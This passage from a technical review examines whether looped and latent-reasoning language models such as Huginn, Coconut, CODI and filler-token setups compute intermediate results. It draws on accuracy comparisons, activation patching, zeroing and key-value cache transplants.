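An improvement of 20 points on single operations shrinks to less than 6 points on problems that need four. Huginn's 19 percent on the three-number sums, which need two operations, would correspond to an accuracy of $p$ = 0.44 per operation, and so to 3.6 percent on four-operation problems. This crude estimate isn't far from Huginn's score on GSM8K, so weak arithmetic may be enough to explain the low scores. Varying the number of recurrent steps on the three-number sums would be more informative, because accuracy there has room to rise or fall.

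A model can solve some GSM8K problems without writing any steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, to answer directly, using about 386,000 problems from GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of the dataset. It answered 16.8 percent of the same 1,319 test problems correctly. Huginn is far larger but was given only eight examples. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice at answering without written steps, which more recurrent steps would not fix.

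### Larger gains when Huginn writes

Extra depth helps Huginn much more when it can write out a solution. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, fine-tuned Huginn to follow instructions and let it generate text freely on all 1,319 problems. Here are their results beside the others (strict scores for Geiping and colleagues):

| Recurrent steps | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
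|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, answer only | – | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Geiping and colleagues, written steps | 0.0% | – | – | 34.8% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, free text | – | 26.7% | 38.2% | 39.1% | 39.7% |

Between 8 and 32 steps, accuracy rose by 12 points with free text and by half a point with answers only. The comparison isn't clean, because Jin and colleagues used a fine-tuned model and different prompts. But the difference makes sense, because a model that writes its working has to do only one small operation at a time, and it goes through the whole loop again for every token. Depth can make each operation more reliable without combining several in one pass. The large gains Huginn's makers report on GSM8K are therefore compatible with the small ones Lu and colleagues found.

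Huginn's makers also report gains on multiple-choice tests, where the standard scoring compares the probabilities of the options and the model writes nothing. These are closer to the conditions of Lu and colleagues:

| Test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps | Share of the gain reached by step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 80.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.0% | 35.2% | 38.2% | 70% |
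| MMLU | 23.4% | 25.3% | 31.4% | 24% |

So Huginn can benefit from more depth without writing out intermediate steps. However, its accuracy rose more in total on SciQ, a set of science questions that Geiping and colleagues describe as straightforward recall, than on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test. A drop in accuracy at 4 steps is therefore not specific to reasoning. It may only show that Huginn's states are not yet usable so far below the average training depth. The timing is more informative, since the gains on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, mostly came after step 8. Still, MMLU accuracy at 4 and 8 steps is about the same as guessing among four options, so the same floor effect could hide earlier progress.

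Jin and colleagues found that much of the benefit of depth comes from processing earlier tokens more fully. They ran Huginn for only 8 recurrent steps on each new token, starting from its usual random state, but let that token attend to earlier tokens that had gone through all 32 steps. Accuracy on GSM8K was 39.6 percent, the same as with 32 steps for every token. When they stopped every token after 8 steps, accuracy was 13.3 points lower. Huginn uses the same weights at every step, so the main difference between the two 8-step conditions was how far the model had processed the earlier tokens. They had fine-tuned Huginn to work this way, but the result suggests that 32 consecutive steps at the current position are often unnecessary.

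The same method could be applied to the three-number sums by processing the question for 32 steps and the last position for only 8. If accuracy held up, the model would probably be doing much of the calculation at earlier positions, which Lu and colleagues did not decode.

### Ending latent reasoning early

Hidden steps are easy to remove in Coconut and CODI because the latent stretch ends wherever the researcher puts the closing marker. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker after 0 to 5 latent tokens and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. For example, if the answers after 0 to 6 tokens were 12, 30, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70, the first match with the final answer would come after two tokens, and the stable match, from which the answer no longer changes, would come after four.

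All the models needed at least some of their latent tokens on GSM8k-Aug, but they rarely needed any on PrOntoQA and ProsQA, two logic tests with invented categories. A short problem might state that Tom is a bompus, that every bompus is a wumpus and that every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. PrOntoQA problems take six such steps and ProsQA problems take three to six. Models that wrote out their reasoning still needed 47 to 98 percent of it on these tests.

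This changes how to interpret an earlier result from Coconut's developers, who decoded the first latent token on ProsQA and found probability spread over several categories. They took the spread as a sign that the model was exploring several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the category with the highest probability was already the model's final answer, so the model didn't need further latent tokens to choose among the categories.

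The test measures agreement with the model's own final answer, and agreement was nearly complete. Guessing doesn't explain this, since a guess would agree only half the time on a true-or-false test such as PrOntoQA. The final answer may be wrong, but most of the models were highly accurate on the logic tests.

### Matching the training data

Coconut on GPT-2 Small scored 98.0 percent on ProsQA, while a model that answers directly scored only 76.0 percent, even though the latent tokens seem to do little on this task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced the gap to training. Coconut had learned from written solutions and made more passes over the data, while the direct model had seen only questions and answers.

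To remove this advantage, they trained single models that could answer directly, after written steps or after latent tokens, with special markers to select the mode. All three modes then shared the same weights and training data. The table gives the accuracy with latent tokens minus the accuracy of direct answers, in percentage points:

| Method and base model | GSM8k-Aug, separate models | GSM8k-Aug, one model | ProsQA, separate models | ProsQA, one model |
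|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | +16.3 | −0.3 | +22.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +5.6 | +0.9 | +9.8 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | +25.4 | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | +25.9 | −2.4 | +11.2 | −0.4 |

The advantage disappears on ProsQA, as it does on PrOntoQA. It also mostly disappears on GSM8k-Aug, where the early-stopping test had seemed to show that the latent tokens matter. The two results are compatible because they concern different models. A model that has always had six latent tokens may depend on them and fail without them, but one that has also practised answering directly can often manage without them. Early stopping tests whether a trained model relies on its latent tokens, while the matched comparison tests whether those tokens give it a new ability.

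The estimates for GSM8k-Aug are not very stable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model on Llama-3.2-1B lost 2.4 points, but they note that Cywiński and colleagues, whose method they followed, found a gain of 4.9. Both changes are much smaller than the gap of about 25 points between separately trained models. Written steps still outperformed latent tokens on GSM8k-Aug by 3.5 to 29.3 points after the training was matched.

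This evidence doesn't show that the model skips the intermediate steps in direct mode. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, it may combine facts within its layers as it processes the question.

### More positions without more depth

Filler tokens add computation in a different way. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can read only what the previous layers have produced, at the same position or earlier ones. A row of dots gives the model more places to compute, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of layers between question and answer:

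| Extra computation | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|
| None, in a model with $L$ layers | $L$ |
| Huginn with $r$ recurrent steps | $4r + 4$ |
| $m$ latent tokens | $(m + 1)L$ |
| $m$ filler tokens | $L$ |

Despite this limit, Brauer and colleagues measured considerable gains. Their prompts included five solved examples that also contained filler. These are the accuracies they report without filler and with a helpful amount of it:

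| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | about 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

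Choosing the best filler length after seeing the results can exaggerate a gain, but on the systems of equations, every length tested improved accuracy significantly in the statistical sense. Accuracy eventually fell again with very long filler.

Filler placed before the question gave no gain. This is a useful control because the prompt contains the same extra tokens, but the model cannot yet use them to work on the question. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally. On the one-fact sums, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. A scrambled sequence provides just as many positions, so accuracy depends on more than the amount of computation. Brauer and colleagues suggest that filler must not disrupt the model.

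On the two-fact sums, counting filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers (9 percent) from wrong to right. Its overall accuracy rose only slightly, so many other answers must have changed from right to wrong.

The effect also varies between models. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43 to 47 percent on the letter task and not at all on addition. Kimi K2.5, which had been trained to reason in writing, rose from 31 to 46 percent on the systems of equations when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning. In the attempts where it produced the filler itself, accuracy rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens.

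### Extra computation and intermediate results

These gains are good evidence that the models use the filler positions, but accuracy alone doesn't show what they compute there. On the one-fact sums, DeepSeek V3 might retrieve the fact more reliably, add more accurately, or refine a guess for longer. The evidence for intermediate results comes from the values that Brauer and colleagues decoded. A flat accuracy curve is equally ambiguous, because extra steps may not help a model that already computes the intermediate results without them.

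A more specific test would vary the number of operations, as Curth and colleagues did with their family stories. Prompt length could confound this test, because Huginn apparently needed more steps to use longer prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Geiping and colleagues found that its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 recurrent steps with no solved examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same, so the reasoning they required had not become longer.

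They also let Huginn stop as soon as two successive steps gave nearly the same prediction. In free-form replies to exam questions, it stopped an average of 3.5 steps earlier on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios. We might expect the opposite if each recurrent step were a step of reasoning, although most tokens in such replies are ordinary prose.

For the arithmetic task, one could compare problems like 2\*3 and 2\*3+1 in prompts of equal length, using only operations that Huginn can usually do on their own. If accuracy on the two-operation problems levelled off at a later recurrent step, Huginn would probably be doing more computation on them. But as with the family stories, it might only be settling more slowly on a single guess.

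## Changing hidden states to test whether intermediate values are used

Researchers test whether the model uses the 6 to get the 7 by changing a hidden state and checking whether the answer changes as the arithmetic predicts. A lens can show only that the hidden state contains a 6, and an accuracy test can show only that extra steps help.

### Present in the state or used for the answer

A value can be decodable without affecting the output. A model might compute the 6 in 2\*3+1 but recall the 7 from memory. It might also store the 6 at several positions and use only one. In Fu and colleagues' two-loop model, the bridge entity was perfectly decodable, yet the model failed on most new combinations of facts.

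Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses an intermediate value. The researcher runs the model on two questions, a target and a donor, and copies one hidden state from the donor run into the same place in the target run. The model then finishes the target run with the copied state in place of the original.

Take 2\*3+1 as the target, and suppose that a lens decodes a 6 at some layer and position. A good donor is 2\*4+5, which has the intermediate result 8 and the answer 13. The output after the patch depends on what the replaced state was doing:

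| The replaced state | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| holds the intermediate result, and the model uses it | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| holds the intermediate result, but the model doesn't use it | 7 |
| holds the finished answer | 13 |
| clashes with the rest of the run | some other token |

The donor needs a different final operation from the target. If the donor were 2\*4+1, a state holding the 8 and a state holding the finished answer would both lead to 9, so the test could not distinguish them.

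A second donor, (8 − 2) + 5, tests whether copying alone changes the output. Its intermediate result is also 6, so the output should stay at 7. If the output changes, the patch has disturbed something other than the intermediate result.

### Swapping values in CODI

The earlier patching study of CODI that Dilgren and Wiegreffe drew on came close to this design. The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, then each member recruits 2 more, so the intermediate values are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24.

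They then replaced one latent token at a time with an average taken over other prompts. Accuracy did not change when those prompts had the same intermediate result as the original. When they had a different one, accuracy dropped clearly, but only at the third and fifth latent tokens, where the lens had found the first and second intermediate results.

A drop in accuracy could still mean that the patch just disrupted the model, so the researchers also checked which answer it gave. If the fifth latent token holds 20 instead of 16, the predicted answer is 8 + 20 = 28 team members. The model gave the predicted answer much more often after these patches than after random replacements, but still in only a modest share of cases.

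The modest share is understandable, because the question was still there and its answer was still 24. In a further test, the researchers obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent tokens raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Averages from other prompts with the same intermediate results worked as well as the original latent tokens, while averages from prompts with different intermediate results didn't help. The intermediate results in the latent tokens are therefore enough for some correct answers, but the model usually relies on the question as well.

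### Decodable at six positions, used at the first few

On their two-hop problems, Liang and Pan could decode the intermediate result at all six latent tokens, but patching showed that the model depends mainly on the early ones.

They first changed an input, then copied single hidden states from the original run into the altered run to see whether this restored the original answer. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, for example, doubling the 9 to 18 changes the intermediate result from 5 to 9 and the answer from 21 to 37. Copying the state after the second layer at the marker that opens the latent stretch always restored the original answer. States from the first two latent tokens did so about 70 to 80 percent of the time at their most effective layers, and states from the later latent tokens never did.

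Next they swapped states between problems with the same final input but different intermediate results. In a separate test, they blocked the answer position from reading the latent stretch, apart from one position at a time:

| Position | Swap changes the answer | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy if only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
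| Latent token 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent token 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent token 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Latent token 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Latent token 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent token 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | – | 0% | 4% |

Accuracy was 3.8 percent when the whole stretch was blocked. Swapping the opening marker has a large effect, but leaving it as the only readable position does not help, presumably because the marker's influence passes through the latent tokens that follow it.

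The intermediate result can be decoded from the fifth latent token, and the model can answer almost half of the problems when it has nothing else to read. But replacing that token with the donor's hardly ever produces the donor's answer, because the earlier copies of the result are still in place. The model doesn't normally need the fifth token's copy, even though it would score similarly to the first copy under a lens.

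The donor and target share their final input here, so a state holding the donor's finished answer would also pass the swap test. Liang and Pan rule this out with another result, in which they altered the final input instead. Restoring the latent tokens never repaired the answer, but restoring the answer position after the second layer always did. If the latent tokens had held the finished answer, restoring them should have helped.

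On three-hop problems, the effects of patching followed the order of the calculation. Patching the first few latent tokens repaired changes to the first two inputs. Changes to the third input needed a patch at the closing marker, and changes to the fourth needed one at the answer position. This is better evidence that the model computes in sequence than the order in which values become decodable, because each patch also shows that the model uses the information at that position.

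On longer chains, hidden states can matter even when they can't be decoded. Lenses and classifiers found only the last one or two intermediate results, but patching the latent tokens still partly reversed the effect of changing earlier inputs. This reversal was generally weaker the earlier the input was, which fits Liang and Pan's argument that the model keeps a compressed summary of the early steps.

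### Removing latent tokens

A simpler intervention is to delete a state and measure the effect on the answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* with Coconut and CODI on three base models, from GPT-2 to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They replaced one of the six latent tokens with a vector of zeros, let the model compute the later ones as usual, and counted how often the final answer changed.

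On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10 to 20 percent of cases, or more, for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10 percent. Some latent tokens, often those in the middle, mattered more than others. The rates were generally higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for stronger base models.

Li and colleagues infer that arithmetic relies more on the latent tokens than commonsense questions do. This may be right, but numerical answers are also easier to change than multiple-choice ones. A slight disturbance can turn a 70 into a 71, whereas a multiple-choice answer changes only if the model switches to another option. The measure also counts changes from one wrong number to another, so it does not show how often a correct calculation was lost.

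A more basic weakness of zeroing is that, unlike with swapping, researchers can't predict which new answer it should produce. An all-zero latent token is also unlike anything the model saw in training, so if the answer changes, the cause may be a lost intermediate result or the unfamiliar input itself. The averages used in the earlier CODI study are safer because they are closer to ordinary latent tokens.

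Low rates are also hard to interpret, because other latent tokens may compensate for the missing one. Li and colleagues zeroed one step, then decoded the model after each later step to measure how far the effect reached. In models that write out their reasoning, changing a step mainly affected the next one, but in Coconut and CODI the effect often skipped the next step and appeared later. Because there are several routes from a latent token to the answer, removing one token probably understates how much the model uses the values in the whole sequence.

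In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by removing the entire sequence of latent vectors from Coconut-style models. Only 10.7 percent of the answers changed, so almost nine in ten did not depend on any of the latent vectors. When they kept the first vector and removed the rest, 8.7 percent changed.

Chang and colleagues also transplanted complete sequences from one problem to another. Replacing the written steps of an ordinary chain of thought changed 95.0 percent of the answers, while replacing the latent vectors changed 2.5 percent. They still conclude that latent vectors transfer a plan from the donor, citing a direction score of 48.3 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for written steps. If this score is the share of cases in which the output moved towards the donor's answer, as its name suggests, 48.3 percent is no better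 than a coin toss.

In the same models, a small edit to an early latent vector changed up to 24.1 percent of the answers. Chang and colleagues chose the direction of the edit by calculating what would make the correct answer more likely. The changed answers show that the output is sensitive to the vector, but the edit would work whether or not the vector had held an intermediate result, because the researchers supplied the information about the answer.

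These results probably differ from Liang and Pan's because the models differ in how easily they can do without their latent tokens. Liang and Pan's three-layer model has little capacity to solve the problem from the inputs alone, while a larger model can often do so, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe's comparisons with matched training data also suggest.

### Transplanting the filler

DeepSeek V3 had no training in latent reasoning, so it has no dedicated channel for it that could be swapped. Brauer and colleagues instead changed what the answer position can read from the filler dots. For every position in the text, each attention layer stores a key and a value, two vectors that later positions use to look up information. These stored vectors form the key-value cache. Brauer and colleagues copied the filler's part of the cache from one problem into another without changing the question.

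Attention is the natural route to disrupt. Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8 percent, at layer 40. With filler, it falls to 3 or 4 percent at that layer, and the filler receives 13 percent with 10 dots or 18 percent with 100.

For the one-fact sums, the two problems shared the given number but needed different facts. If the target is the atomic number of silicon plus 62, the answer is 76. With tungsten as the donor, a complete swap would change it to 136. For the systems of equations, the problems shared the final arithmetic but had different middle values. These are the results for 100 dots:

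| Task | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer before | Rank after | Output becomes the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 500 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 409 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |

On the one-fact sums, the swap rate rose to 22 percent when the model had originally got the donor's question right and the target's wrong.

The swap rate counts only the cases in which the donor's answer ranks first, so it can't distinguish a transplant that did nothing from one that moved 136 into second place behind 76. The ranks show that the donor's answer typically moved much closer to first place, even though it didn't get there in 87 percent of the one-fact pairs.

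However, a better rank is less specific evidence than a swap. If the transplant made the model less certain and spread its probability over many plausible sums, 136 would rise along with 135 and 120. The answer to a third problem with the same given number would be a matched control. If that answer's rank improved as much as the rank of the donor's answer, the transplant would have made the model less certain in general without carrying over a particular fact.

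On the systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7 percent of pairs. Full swaps to the donor's answer made up 6.4 percent of all pairs, and the other 28.3 percent gave a third answer, probably because the model received two incompatible sets of numbers. In the example with bec = 50, the answer is 129. A donor with bec = 40 would give 80, 59 and 118 as intermediate values and 89 as the answer. After the transplant, the filler holds 80, 59 and 118, while the question still gives 50. Since the answer position can read both, it may combine values from the two calculations and produce neither 129 nor 89.

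This explanation is a guess, but the one-fact sums support it a little. They have only one hidden value to replace, and with them the donor's answer won outright twice as often.

Brauer and colleagues obtained their best evidence from the two-fact sums, where they replaced only some of the filler. Using pairs that differed in just one fact, they compared the dots where the lens finds that fact with all the others:

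| Part of the filler replaced | Places gained, first fact | Full swaps, first fact | Places gained, second fact | Full swaps, second fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 positions | 70 | 7.4% | 58 | 2.8% |
| Positions where the fact is decodable (12 or 16) | 65 | 4.4% | 49 | 1.1% |
| All other positions (41 or 37) | 12 | 0.0% | 12 | 0.2% |

The donor's answer started at rank 88 or 90. Replacing the hidden states at 12 positions moved it almost as far as replacing them at all 53, while replacing them at the other 41 had little effect. General disruption of the model can't easily explain this difference. The result also shows that the lens correctly identified the positions that matter, which makes its other readings of this model more credible.

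What those positions pass on is less certain, because in every pair the model should give the donor's answer whether it adopts only the donor's intermediate value or the donor's finished sum. If the target is tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6 = 80) and the donor is gold plus carbon (79 + 6 = 85), the output 85 could come from a transplanted 79 or a transplanted 85. The correct sum was sometimes decodable at the filler positions too, so finished sums could account for part of the effect. A donor with a different second element, such as gold plus oxygen (79 + 8 = 87), would distinguish the two explanations. Replacing only the positions for the first fact should then give 79 + 6 = 85 if they hold the fact, and 87 if they hold the sum.

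### Cutting and swapping Huginn's input

Huginn receives the question again at every recurrent step, so researchers can change the question halfway through a run without editing the state. Wang and Reid used this to test whether Huginn stores its answer or keeps recomputing it. If the state stores the answer, an answer that Huginn has computed by step 7 should remain after the question is removed at step 8.

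They first weakened the re-injected question on eight prompts. With the question at 75 percent of its normal strength, Huginn gave its original next token on seven or eight of the prompts. With the question at 25 percent or less, it gave the original token on none of them, even when they weakened the question for only the last four of the 16 steps.

The answer's median rank was 11 up to step 7. When they removed the question entirely from step 8 onwards, the rank worsened to 2,749 at step 8 and then to about 40,000, which they treat as chance level.

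This doesn't quite prove that the state had no memory. Huginn never trained without a question, so when the adapter is given only the previous state, it may produce a vector that the next blocks can't process. The answer would then be lost even if the state had stored it.

The second experiment avoids the unnatural input. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. Partway through a run on one prompt, they started injecting the other. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they swapped prompts as late as step 12. The old answer faded within about two steps, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

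This result rules out a state that settles on an answer early and carries it to the end regardless of the input, but it doesn't rule out a memory that updates whenever the question changes. Together, the two experiments support Wang and Reid's conclusion that Huginn continually recomputes its answer and retains earlier work for only about two steps. The exact number of steps is uncertain because the experiments used so few prompts.

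If a token in Huginn keeps a good rank over many steps, such as rank 1 from step 3 to step 16, the model has therefore more likely produced the same result again at every step than found it once and stored it. The settling that Blayney and colleagues measured is compatible with this, because repeating the same calculation on the same question gives the same state.

The same applies to intermediate results. If 6 ranks well at every step while Huginn computes 2\*3+1, the model may be keeping it for a later addition, or it may be producing both 6 and 7 afresh at each step, in which case the two tokens would stay near the top together.

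A swap could also improve the ordering test. We could replace 2\*3+1 with 2\*4+1 at step 8 and decode every block from then on. If Huginn multiplies first, 8 should overtake 6 before 9 overtakes 7. Comparing 8 with 6 would cancel a general preference for digits, and we would know when the new calculation started. Copying would also be less of a concern because neither 8 nor 9 appears in either question, although both would have to be absent from the solved examples.

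### Edits that the model undoes

Swapping the whole question shows that the output depends on the question, but not that the model uses any particular intermediate value. To test that, Wang and Reid chose questions whose answers depend on an unstated concept and replaced that concept's direction in the hidden state with another concept's. They found both directions with the Jacobian lens. In the riddle about the boot-shaped country, for example, replacing Italy with Japan should change the answer to the yen.

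| Model | Where they made the edit | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro | loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro | loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | last three lens windows | 13% |
| Huginn | last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | second-to-last window only | 3% |

The edits to Ouro failed for different reasons depending on the loop. When Wang and Reid edited only loop 2 and the answer didn't change, the new answer had reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop. The later loops then undid the edit, and by the end of loop 4 the new answer had fallen to a median rank of 44 and the original answer had returned to rank 1. When they edited only loop 4, the original answer was already at rank 1, and the new one typically got no higher than 11.

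Ouro can therefore use an intermediate concept even when an attempt to change that concept fails. A researcher who edited only loop 2 would have underestimated how much the model relies on such concepts.

Removing a concept can be even more misleading. When Wang and Reid deleted the direction of the concept that the question was about, Ouro kept 71 percent of its correct answers, while deleting the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer. When they deleted the concept's direction in loop 2 alone, Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers, which made the concept seem unused in that loop. But when they removed the ten directions that best described each state in loop 2, it kept only 6 of the 42.

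A large deletion could do this just by damaging the state. To check, Wang and Reid removed ten directions belonging to random words, and the three models kept 87 to 97 percent of their answers. So the damage depended mostly on which directions they removed. But ten directions contain much more than one concept, so the wider deletion shows that loop 2 matters but not which value it contributes.

Edits to Huginn fade quickly, as its old answers did after the question changed. Editing only in the last lens window had the same effect as editing in all three, and editing one window earlier had almost no effect. This matches the range of each Jacobian lens, which can read the model for only one or two steps. Huginn's low success rate also reflects its limited ability, since it answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly without any edit.

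Replacing 6 with 8 in Huginn's state for 2\*3+1 would face the same difficulty. If we made the edit at step 8 and the output stayed at 7, Huginn could have recomputed the 6 from the question. If we made it in the last step, it might come after the block that does the addition. We would have to repeat the edit after every block for at least the last two steps, and also test an equally strong edit towards an unrelated word to measure the damage from editing itself. If the output still stayed at 7, we would need to know that the same method can change an answer in a case where Huginn definitely uses the edited value.
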